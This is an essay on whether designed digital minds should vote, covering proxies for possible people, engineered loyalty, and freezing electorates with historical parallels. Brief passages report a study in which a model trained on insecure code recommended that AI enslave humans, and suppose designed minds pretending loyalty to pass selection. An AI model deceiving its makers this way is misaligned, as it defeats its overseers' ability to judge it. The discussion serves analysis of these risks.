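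In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing an AI to have particular motives is not generally wrong, but warn that engineered consent is an unreliable safeguard. They note that exact copies of committed minds could enforce either minority rights or tyranny. Developing this method to protect humans therefore also shows a dictator how to use it.

The proposal is easier to defend if it fixes fewer of the minds' opinions. Minds designed only to refuse to kill or rob humans would resemble well-brought-up children and could still disagree about taxes. Minds that defended one distribution of property, and designed their successors to defend it too, would lock it in. Humans who came to think the distribution unjust could not change it, even though the designers had meant to protect them.

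### How far can training set a model's politics?

Language models offer some evidence of how far training can shape political opinions, whether or not they could ever vote. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, and most of them came out left of centre. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet to hold conversations, scored near the centre on average but often gave incoherent answers. Rozado also moved a model clearly to the left or right with a modest amount of extra training on partisan writing. His results suggest that much of a chatbot's leaning comes from later training, though they don't show that companies intended it.

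These leanings are less stable than they appear from the scores. In the same year, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when researchers reworded a question or let them reply freely instead of choosing from a list. Owners can also shift a chatbot's leaning after releasing it. The New York Times reported in 2025 that updates to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the political questions the newspaper tested. Some of these updates changed only the chatbot's standing instructions.

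Training can also have effects its designers did not intend. Bradley and Saad note that it is difficult to change a language model's behaviour in only one narrow area. After Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code in 2025, about a fifth of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were disturbing, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans.

All these studies tested models that are now old, and none shows that a company can build a mind with fixed political convictions. But a maker might not need to do so reliably. If only one trained mind in 1,000 turned out to be loyal, the maker could copy that one and discard the rest. It would first have to identify the loyal mind, which could be hard if the others knew about the selection and pretended to be loyal.

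### Could human voters pass the same tests?

Election officials could refuse to register anyone whose values somebody else had deliberately shaped. That rule would exclude Ruth, because the elders ran her school to make her a believer. If officials applied it only to digital minds, they would be treating Seth worse because of his origin, which is hard to justify if he is otherwise like Ruth.

Democracies have accepted voters like Ruth. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that some of the children might want a different life and that the courts should hear their views. The argument was about schooling, and children who stayed Amish could still vote as adults.

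Officials could instead test whether people had reflected on their values, but many humans would fail. Christman accepts that most people don't know themselves as well as some theories of autonomy require, but argues that a liberal state must still treat them as speaking for their own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes ideal autonomy, which few people may reach, from basic autonomy, which most adults must count as having, partly because equal political standing depends on it. Seth should have to meet the same low standard as Ruth. A higher standard might even favour designed minds, since a company could train them to pass the test.

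Independence from the maker is a better test of whether a designed voter's vote should count, because officials can apply it without judging anyone's opinions. They could check whether the maker can rewrite the voter's mind, switch the voter off or find out how it voted. Most human adults would pass, because parents can't edit a grown child's beliefs and the secret ballot keeps employers and landlords from learning how the people who depend on them voted.

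Officials could also compare the votes of all the minds made by one company. If 10,000 of them voted the same way through ten years of scandals and recessions, they probably couldn't change their minds about politics. But some human congregations vote almost as uniformly, and nobody should lose a vote for agreeing with other people. The pattern would be better evidence against the company than against any one voter.

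Seth could pass the independence test on the day his buyer signed away all control over him. He would still vote for the elders' party, as his buyer had intended, and so would every other mind the company made to the same design.

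## Who should decide whether new voters are created?

Before the company built Seth, somebody had to decide to create him. Without a rule about such decisions, companies will probably make most of them. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* widely expected companies to be the main producers of early digital minds. Their median estimate was that humans would have intentionally created only 37 per cent of the digital minds existing ten years after the first. The rest would be by-products of systems built for something else.

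A society could instead vote on whether to create new minds, but it would have to settle whose votes to count. In the river case, the farmers exist whether or not parliament approves the dam, so we can compare their lives under the two options. Seth, however, exists only if the vote goes in favour of creating him. In that case it affects him more than anyone, because his whole life depends on it, whereas a vote against creating him deprives nobody of anything. Who is affected therefore depends on the result.

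Human politics has a milder form of the same difficulty. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit distinguishes choices that leave the same people in existence from choices that change who exists or how many people there are. He thought changes in number raised the hardest questions. A parliament that raises child benefit may change the number of people slowly and unpredictably, whereas one that votes to start a million digital minds changes it deliberately.

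### A proxy for everyone who might exist

Theorists who want future people to have a say usually propose that living people vote on their behalf. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give this task to the whole electorate. They admit that people who have no children and are too old to have any may lack a genetic interest in future generations. But they think it would be insulting, and perhaps self-fulfilling, to design institutions as if these people had no moral interest in future generations either.

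In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Arrhenius objects that they don't explain why the electorate would represent future people well. He instead imagines that each possible future person has a "guardian angel", a proxy who votes for whatever is best for that person alone. No real parliament could arrange this, but Arrhenius uses it to work out what would follow from fully representing future people.

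How a proxy votes depends on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Arrhenius first supposes that it can. A proxy then votes to create a person whose life would be good and not to create one whose life would be bad. He adds six assumptions:

1. Everyone who can adequately use a vote has one, with a weight proportional to their stake in the decision.
2. All future people, and present people who can't adequately use a vote, have proxies whose votes carry weights proportional to the stakes of the people they represent.
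3. A person's stake in a choice between two options is the size of the difference between their welfare under one and under the other. The scale of welfare has a true zero and allows comparisons between people.
4. If a person exists under only one of the options, their stake is their welfare under that option.
5. Everyone who votes for themselves chooses the option that is better for them.
6. Voters compare the options two at a time, and in each pair the option with more weighted votes ranks higher.

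Under these assumptions, the votes rank the options by the total welfare of everyone who would exist, as total utilitarianism does.

To prove this, let *a* be a person's welfare under option A and *b* the same person's welfare under option B, and count welfare as zero where the person doesn't exist. Everyone who does better under A adds *a* − *b* to the vote for A, and everyone who does better under B adds *b* − *a* to the vote for B. A's lead is therefore the sum of *a* − *b* over everyone, which is A's total welfare minus B's.

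Brighouse and Fleurbaey had already proved a similar result for a population that stays the same whatever the voters choose. Arrhenius extended it to choices that change who exists. The result still holds if some people vote for the general good instead of their own interests, because their votes add to the lead of the option with the higher total.

### When 200,000 barely good lives win

Suppose a society has to choose which of two populations to create, and nobody alive now would gain or lose either way. The first would contain 1,000 people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. The second would contain 200,000 people with lives only just worth living, each with a welfare of 1. The proxies for the first population have 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 weighted votes, and the proxies for the second have 200,000 × 1 = 200,000, so the second population wins by two to one.

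Larger numbers can always make up for lower welfare. If each life in the second population were worth only 0.01, slightly more than 10 million people would be enough to win. Parfit argued in 1984 that adding up welfare leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius's voters reach the same conclusion by majority rule.

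Existing people can't prevent this by voting against it. Suppose the 1,000 people with excellent lives are already here, and a proposal would add 199,000 more, leaving everyone with a welfare of 1. Each existing person would lose 99, so they cast 99,000 weighted votes against the proposal. Proxies for the newcomers, who don't exist yet, cast 199,000 in favour. The proposal passes even though every existing person voted against it.

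### If nobody can gain by existing

Many philosophers deny that existing can make anyone better off than never existing. If Seth had never existed, there would have been no Seth to be worse off. On this view, a person who would exist under only one option has nothing at stake, and Arrhenius assumes that the person's proxy would abstain or vote at random. If the proxies abstain, the choice between the two new populations is tied at zero, and the 1,000 residents defeat the proposal to add newcomers by 99,000 to zero.

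Arrhenius shows that the votes then rank options by the total welfare of the people who would exist whichever option is chosen. He calls this Necessitarian Total Utilitarianism. Most future people's existence depends on what we choose, so he expects that "the present people will rule the world".

This protects residents from being outvoted by possible people, but it doesn't protect the people residents create. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke, whose life would contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pummer thinks pressing it would clearly be wrong, and that there is some reason against it from Zeke's own point of view. But if nobody can be worse off for existing, Zeke's proxy has no reason to object, and a resident who would get a moment's amusement from pressing the button could win the vote alone.

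We could let proxies vote against bad lives but not for good ones. That fits a common belief that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. However, suppose a company wants to create a million minds and expects all but one to live very well. If existing people have no preference, the unhappy mind's proxy casts the only vote and defeats the proposal. Human reproduction would fail the same test. Shulman and Bostrom mention versions of this view in which good lives can offset bad ones. These would let the company create the million minds, but they would also let it create a thousand wretched lives as long as it created enough happy ones.

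### Accept the result or reject the proxies?

Arrhenius leaves open two responses to his theorem. We could treat it as a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because that conclusion follows partly from democratic ideas. Or we could treat the conclusion as so absurd that it refutes this way of representing future people, and with it the idea that votes should be proportional to stakes.

The theorem gives only weak support to the Repugnant Conclusion, because the fourth assumption counts a possible person's whole life as something that person stands to gain. People who reject total utilitarianism are likely to reject this assumption too.

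Equal votes do worse than votes weighted in proportion to stakes, so proportional weights aren't the main problem either. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö compares ten billion possible people who would be very happy with eleven billion whose lives would be barely worth living. If each possible person's proxy has one vote, the eleven billion win. If the votes are weighted by stakes, the ten billion win, though a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still defeat them.

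Angell and Huseby discuss another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. But a possible person's proxy would have good reason to use all of it on whether that person will exist, so the larger population would win on numbers alone.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem also allows giving priority to the worst-off. That would help the larger population here, because its members are worse off. If each person's weight were the square root of their welfare, someone at 100 would have only ten times the weight of someone at 1.

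| Voting rule | 1,000 people at welfare 100 | 200,000 people at welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight equal to welfare | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| One vote each | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Weight equal to the square root of welfare | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| No stake in existing | 0 | 0 |

The problem therefore comes mainly from letting proxies vote on behalf of people who may never exist. Arrhenius notes that affected people might sometimes have a veto, and sometimes only a right to join the discussion. If the 1,000 residents could veto a plan that took away nearly all their welfare, the newcomers' proxies could argue for it but not impose it.

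Tännsjö would give merely possible people no proxies. He argues that major political decisions don't affect people in the distant future, in the ordinary sense of "affect". A large policy changes who marries whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive owes their existence to it. Suppose we dispose of nuclear waste carelessly, and people 300 years from now have poor lives that are still worth living. With a safer policy, other people would have lived instead of them, so our choice makes none of them worse off. Tännsjö still believes the careless policy would be wrong, but not because it wrongs any particular person.

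He concludes that voters deciding about the future should try to find the morally right answer instead of adding up interests. As a total utilitarian, he would accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but he considers imaginary constituents a fanciful way of reaching it.

This is a sensible account of what voters should try to do, but it depends heavily on their judgment. Condorcet's argument for trusting large electorates fails if most voters would profit from creating obedient workers, because they may all make the same mistake. Tännsjö does not say what procedure would make good judgment likely.

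His argument about the distant future also applies less well to digital minds than to humans. A company could store a finished mind and start it next year, whatever parliament decides about its wages. That mind would exist either way, and the decision would make its life better or worse. We can therefore defend a proxy for it in the debate on wages even if we reject proxies for minds that may never exist.

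### Minds with far more at stake

The theorem's implications are worse for humans if some possible minds would have much more at stake than any human. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea goes back to Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose.

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Some minds would cost less to keep alive. Designers could also spare a mind from boredom, give it pleasures as intense as the worst torments, or give it desires that are very easy to satisfy. Some of these routes depend on a particular theory of well-being, but because there are so many, Shulman and Bostrom think it fairly likely that at least one would work.

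In one thought experiment, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the energy for 1,000 humans could support 120,000 digital minds. If every life had a welfare of 100, the minds' proxies would outvote the humans by 12 million to 100,000. The humans would then lose the energy they live on. This would still differ from the Repugnant Conclusion, because all the digital minds would have excellent lives.

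A single mind could win the same vote if its welfare were more than 1,000 times that of one of these humans. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked experts to consider the world ten years after the first digital mind is created. They asked what share of digital minds' welfare would then belong to minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, and the most common was zero. Some experts saw little commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that the comparison with humans made sense.

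But ordinary digital minds might be enough. The survey's median forecast was that their combined capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. The survey probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, so the true figure may be lower.

Under Arrhenius's assumptions, a faction could use digital minds to win a vote without building them, because the minds' proxies could take part as soon as somebody proposed an option in which the minds would exist. A faction could defeat a plan for new hospitals by proposing to spend the money on creating millions of blissful minds instead. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which reserves 0.01 per cent of resources for humans, would also lose. If digital minds could get 120 times as much welfare from that share as humans could, their proxies would outvote the humans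 by 120 to 1.

The same weights would strongly protect minds from terrible lives. If a mind's welfare would be −100,000, its proxy could outvote 1,000 residents who each stood to gain 99 from creating it. That is a good reason to give possible minds some kind of advocate, even if the advocate cannot demand that they be created.

### A majority that creates its own successors

If only existing people voted on whether to create new voters, possible people could never outvote them. Democracies already work this way, since unborn children have no votes on family policy. But it leaves existing voters with great power over those who come later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that living people can shape the desires and circumstances of future people, while people in the remote future can't affect the well-being of those alive now.

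If existing voters decide whether to create new ones, a majority could make itself permanent. Suppose a country has 100 voters, and 52 of them support the governing party. By simple majority, they vote to create 101 digital minds that will reliably support it too. The party can then win every election, since it would have 101 votes to 100 even if all the original voters turned against it. The 52 followed the rule that only existing people vote, but the minds they created count as existing people in every later election.

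Protecting a single law takes fewer minds. If amending it requires a two-thirds vote, 51 loyal minds could block a change that all 100 original voters wanted. Shulman and Bostrom's supermajority of minds made to protect humans would hold power in much the same way.

A quota on new minds would slow this down, and requiring a larger majority to create them would make it harder to start. If creating new voters required 80 of the 100 votes, the party with 52 supporters would need 28 of its opponents to agree. Those opponents could insist that the new minds be free to change their politics, or that each side choose who makes half of them.

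Such a threshold would have been unfair to Swiss women before they had the vote, because they already existed and had a claim to take part. But when voters refuse to create a mind, nobody is left without a vote, and if nobody can gain by existing, nobody has lost anything. The case for a high threshold is therefore much stronger when a country creates voters than when it admits people who already exist. If a company created minds without meeting the threshold, those minds would still have a claim to vote, like the ruler's orphans.

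Some people would rather postpone the decision. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided over a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted more time to prepare, while opponents feared that a delay would mean the first minds arrived when the stakes were higher. While a moratorium lasted, it would at least prevent a temporary majority from creating loyal voters, provided that majority couldn't repeal it.

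Like a permit system, a threshold or a moratorium would also have to make room for the emulated woman who wants one child.

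## Should the electorate be fixed at a founding population?

New Caledonia froze its provincial electoral roll to stop newcomers from outvoting the Kanak. A society that expected digital minds could freeze its whole electorate on the day it adopted its constitution. People could then create as many new minds as they liked, but nobody could win a vote by doing so.

The simplest version gives votes only to the founders. If they are mortal, the electorate shrinks as they die, until the last survivor decides everything. If they are digital, or if medicine stops ageing, they could stay in power indefinitely.

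Founders could instead pass their votes on to their descendants. How many descendants qualify would then depend on whether a child needs one founding parent or two. Suppose half the population belongs to founding families and people marry without regard to who is a founder. If one parent is enough, 75 per cent of the next generation will qualify and 94 per cent of the one after. If both parents must qualify, the figures are 25 per cent and 6 per cent, although founding families would have a strong reason to marry one another, which would raise them. Copies of a founder would have to share the original's vote, or founders could gain votes by copying themselves.

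A third version fixes each bloc's share of the vote, where a bloc might be a country or province, and lets the number of people in it change. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, but each state still has two senators.

Digital minds could make such gaps far wider. Suppose one million founders hold all the votes, and the rest of the population also starts at one million but doubles every year. After ten years, founders are about one in 1,000 of the people bound by the law. If amendments require two-thirds of the votes, 333,334 founders can block any change to the constitution of more than a billion people.

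### Fixed votes for countries

The most detailed recent proposal uses blocs. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) imagine several democratic countries jointly building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job more cheaply than a person. If this AI quickly became far more capable than anyone else's, the project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

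One proposal would give each country a fixed share of the project's votes. With one vote per person, a country could seize power by growing its population fastest, either by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robot carers to produce and raise children. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, and the United States would be less likely to join.

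MacAskill and Hadshar concede that fixed weights could become very disproportionate. Suppose two members each have 100 million people and half the votes. If one grows to 10 billion people while the other stays the same size, each citizen of the larger member will have a hundredth of the voting power of a citizen of the smaller one.

A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes specific shares in such a project, with votes tied to investment instead of population. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules. Countries and companies could buy the last 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes. The United States could make ordinary decisions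 alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

The second condition may matter more than the first. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The note's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds of votes, so the United States might be able to rewrite it alone.

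Both notes prefer an interim arrangement, partly because people will have thought more about world government, and will have AI to help them, by the time they design a permanent one. The draft treaty requires permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim rules in 1964. The United States started with 61 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped every member at 40 per cent. The precedent is encouraging, but giving up control of a satellite network is much easier than giving up control of the most powerful technology in the world.

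In a reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, the forum commenter Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that factions inside each country could also win by growing fastest. He added that people often agree more with some foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one movement might capture several governments.

Suppose a party in one member country trails by 45 million votes to 55 million. Slightly more than 10 million loyal copies would win it the government, and therefore the country's whole fixed share. The party would probably make most of its copies in closely divided countries, much as American presidential campaigns concentrate on swing states. Fixed shares stop one country from outgrowing the others, but each country still has to protect its own elections.

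The reply also weakens the argument that a coalition is safer than a single country. MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that any one democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. They put the chance at 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, if four leaders would have to cooperate. But this assumes that the four leaders' choices are independent. If one fast-growing movement had put them all in office, the chance could be closer to 20 per cent.

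### Everyone alive when the AI starts

An older plan would fix the population whose wishes guide a superintelligent AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would model people's minds instead of holding a vote, and would act where their improved wishes largely agreed. It would consider how strongly people held a wish as well as how many held it, so a strong wish held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak one held by 60 per cent.

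Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should model the minds of everyone alive at the time. He argued that the programmers don't deserve more influence than anyone else, and that including everybody gives people less reason to fight over the AI. To test this, he imagined that al-Qaeda was building the AI and asked what advice he would give its programmers. He couldn't expect them to accept a plan that favoured people like him, and he wouldn't accept one that favoured Muslims. But each side could advise the other to include all of humanity.

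Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains why the plan leaves out animals and the dead. If people ought to care about animals, an improved humanity would decide to protect them anyway, whereas programmers who gave animals direct influence could be making a permanent mistake. The dead can't complain or withdraw their support. Babies and isolated tribes have no power either, but they will have to live in the future the AI shapes, so ignoring them seems worse.

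As Arbital acknowledges, the argument about animals proves too much, because it would equally justify starting with the programmers alone and trusting their improved selves to include everyone else. The main reason to single out living humans is that they are here and could object. Digital minds that already existed would also have to live in that future, and their objections might be very effective.

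One reader of Arbital doubted that living humans are the obvious group to choose. Others might want to count everyone who has ever lived, or to weight people by their current influence. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs.

Yudkowsky meant to fix membership only for the first round. A majority could then extend it (his example is chimpanzees), but he accepts that 80 per cent of humanity might also vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Minds made after the start would have no influence in the first round. But if digital minds counted, any freeze known about in advance would give factions a strong reason to make as many as possible just before it.

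### Athens runs short of citizens

In 451 BC the Athenian assembly, urged by the statesman Pericles, limited citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. Until then an Athenian father had been enough. Existing citizens gained because fewer people would share their paid jury service and their right to own land. When an Egyptian ruler sent Athens a gift of grain a few years later, officials reportedly removed nearly 5,000 people from the citizen roll, leaving about 14,000, though historians doubt the figures.

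The two-parent rule lasted in some form for more than a century, but Athens relaxed it when the city needed people. A plague that began in 430 BC killed perhaps a quarter of the population. Pericles lost both his legitimate sons and persuaded the assembly to enrol his son by Aspasia, a woman from Miletus, as a citizen. In 406 BC Athens freed slaves to row in its fleet and gave them citizenship. It restored the rule three years later but exempted everyone already born. In 322 BC Macedon defeated Athens and imposed a property qualification that took the vote from more than half the citizens, including many with two Athenian parents.

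### Venice closes its council

Venice kept its electorate closed for far longer. Trefler and Puga (2013), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, studied the families in the city's Great Council, a parliament of rich merchants. Before the closure, families often gained and lost seats. Of the 162 with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, and families new to the Council held 13 per cent of the seats. From 1297 the established families made entry steadily harder. By 1323 a man could sit in the Council only if his father and grandfather had done so.

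Venice's ruling families had to enlarge the Great Council before they could close it. It grew from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure. Trefler and Puga argue that the old families used seats to win over rivals who might otherwise have overthrown them. Even so, excluded Venetians plotted against the Great Council in 1300, and an armed revolt nearly succeeded in 1310. The nobles then set up the Council of Ten, a secretive body that hunted down their opponents and later had its own police.

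The nobles also used their votes to take over the most profitable trade. Only they could bid to run the state's merchant galleys. Commoners took part in 27 per cent of the surviving partnership contracts for long-distance trade from 1310 to 1323, but in only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. The sample is small, but the fall is too large to explain by chance, and Trefler and Puga found a similar drop in the papers of a single notary who worked throughout the period.

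The Council occasionally admitted new families in return for money or help in war. In 1381 the nobles admitted families who had helped win a war against Genoa. In the seventeenth century they admitted 125 more for money, but presented this as a reward for service because they believed people were born noble (Raines 1991, *Power or exclusive noble rights*). The price was 100,000 ducats, enough to buy at least a couple of palaces, according to History Walks Venice's *The Venetian Nobility*.

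Noble families still kept dying out. Venice had about 2,500 adult noblemen in the mid-sixteenth century and about 1,100 by 1797, when they governed more than two million people. Davis (1962), in *The Decline of the Venetian Nobility as a Ruling Class*, describes a government short of men to fill its offices. The Council voted to dissolve itself in 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon.

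### The Baltic states go back to 1940

Estonia and Latvia had better grounds for a freeze. The Soviet Union annexed both countries in 1940, and hundreds of thousands of people later moved there from other Soviet republics. When they regained independence in 1991, Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to those who had held it in 1940 and to their descendants, whatever their ethnicity. Most Soviet-era settlers and their children had to apply for citizenship, which left about 30 per cent of residents in each country without it.

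The pre-war families gained control of the new states. Ethnic Estonians won all 101 seats in the parliament elected in 1992, though they made up less than two-thirds of the population. Their leaders could reasonably say that an occupying power had moved the settlers in and that the settlers' votes might end independence. But many of the people they excluded had been born in Estonia.

Both countries loosened the rules within a decade, largely because they wanted to join the European Union. Latvia had planned to let people apply in stages according to age, but parliament dropped the timetable in 1998 and voters upheld the change in a referendum. Stateless residents are now less than a tenth of the population in Latvia and about a twentieth in Estonia. Their share fell partly because some naturalised and partly because others died, emigrated or took Russian passports.

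The trend can also reverse. Estonia had let non-citizens vote in local elections since 1993, but in 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it amended its constitution to restrict this right. Russian citizens lost their local vote at once, and stateless residents lost theirs after that year's elections.

### Kuwait's rulers keep the list

Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 defines the original citizens as people who settled there before 1920 and stayed, together with their descendants. The law mainly benefited established families, who qualified just as oil money was starting to pay for a generous welfare state. Citizens are now less than a third of Kuwait's roughly five million residents. Most of the others are foreign workers, but about 100,000 are stateless people known as Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations.

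The date has stood for more than 60 years, but Kuwait's rulers have still changed the electorate. From the 1960s they naturalised large numbers of Bedouin, whom they expected to balance the urban opposition in parliament. More recently they have been removing people. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and over the following year the government revoked the citizenship of more than 37,000 people. Most were women, many of whom had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis. A founding date gives voters little security if the government can decide who qualifies.

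### If AI guards the roll

Athens and Venice admitted new voters when they needed soldiers or money, and the Baltic states did so when they wanted allies. Founders with capable AI might need none of these from outsiders, because machines could do the work and the fighting. If the founders were digital, they also wouldn't die out as Venice's nobles did.

AI could also enforce the founders' rules more dependably than a human official, who can take a bribe or marry an outsider. Bostrom and Shulman call an AI that enforces an agreement a "treaty bot", and they think such systems might make treaties and constitutions permanent. An exact copy with the same commitment could replace an AI that failed, while a human official's successor may be less devoted to the rules.

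Two groups that distrust each other could build a treaty bot together and make it simple enough for both to understand. Alternatively, the less skilled group could design it and the more skilled group inspect it, so that the more skilled group has no chance to hide a flaw. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the first method can fail if one group can't spot a hidden flaw, and the second if the less skilled group can't build a good enough AI.

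Even a perfect treaty bot would protect only the agreement its makers reached. It would enforce that agreement against minds created later, who had no part in negotiating it.

Bostrom and Shulman give a good argument for some permanence. If wars and revolutions came at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. But they warn against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. We could have a treaty bot protect everyone from murder and theft, including minds that don't exist yet, without also having it keep the list of voters fixed.

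### Does a freeze keep revision open?

Suppose 100 founders split 55 to 45 on a proposal. If the roll is frozen, the losing side can win by changing six people's minds, and the other side can't offset those six by registering copies. The best argument that a freeze protects a revision procedure is that persuasion can still change the result. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill similarly favours locking in a process for deliberating rather than a particular outcome, and compares this to the US Constitutional Convention.

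The Convention is an awkward example, though, because its delegates left the future of slavery to a process in which enslaved people had no vote, and the country abolished slavery 78 years later, after a civil war. A frozen electorate may be free to change any law but rarely change one in favour of the people outside it. Founders who lived off unpaid digital workers would be voting on whether to pay them. Venice's nobles faced a similar choice about trade and kept the best of it for themselves.

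Opinion in ordinary democracies also changes because old voters die and young ones replace them. If the founders never aged, opinion among them could change only if they changed their minds. Yudkowsky asked whether past generations should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. They might have changed their minds after 200 years of argument, but it seems unwise to depend on that.

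How much harm a freeze does depends on how many minds people create after it. If they create only a few, the freeze excludes only a few, but it is also hardly needed, because those few could seldom have changed a result. If they create billions, the freeze may prevent a takeover, but it turns the founders into a tiny ruling class. A freeze makes most sense as an emergency measure, for a period when people can already copy minds and nobody can yet control the copying.

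### Expiry dates

Emergency measures should expire, but an expiry date does little if founders can keep postponing it. India's parliament extended its freeze on seats in 2001 and voted in December 2026 to extend it again. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent rules but no default if the members can't agree on any. The United States could also block any replacement it disliked.

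A stronger clause would specify a rule that takes effect automatically when the freeze ends, such as one vote for each qualified person, unless founders and newcomers separately approve something else. Founders would then have a reason to negotiate before the deadline. But everyone would know the date, so a faction could spend years making loyal minds that would all get the vote at once. The freeze would only delay that faction's takeover unless the society had learned to control copying by then.

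The right length for the freeze is also hard to judge. Five years is about one parliamentary term, but a population of digital minds that doubled every year would be 32 times as large by the end. A fixed end date seems safer than ending the freeze when founders fall below half of the qualified population, because a faction could choose when that happened by creating enough minds.

### Gradual admission

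Admitting newcomers gradually would avoid a sudden change in the electorate. If the electoral roll could grow by at most 2 per cent a year and no founders left it, the founders would keep their majority for about 35 years. With a 5 per cent limit, they would keep it for about 14 years.

Somebody would have to choose who joined first. Venice's nobles made themselves safer by more than doubling their Council, because they picked the new members. A lottery among qualified applicants would take that choice away from the founders. But if one company's minds made up 90 per cent of the applicants, they would win about 90 per cent of the places, so each maker would need a limit as well. In a country of 50 million voters, a growth rate of 2 per cent would create a million places in the first year, and limiting each maker to 1 per cent of them would allow it at most 10,000. Officials would have to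 watch for companies that set up other companies to apply on their behalf.

The queue could also become very long. At 2 per cent a year, the same country would take about 154 years to admit a billion minds. Gradual admission treats newcomers reasonably only if the society also limits how many it creates and gives those waiting protections that the founders can't vote away.

Estonia and Latvia eventually gave automatic citizenship to children born to stateless residents, so that parents would no longer pass on their exclusion. Digital minds have no natural generations, and a copy made today could still be waiting for the vote in 1,000 years. The law would have to set a date for each copy to receive the vote, and founders alone should not be able to postpone it.
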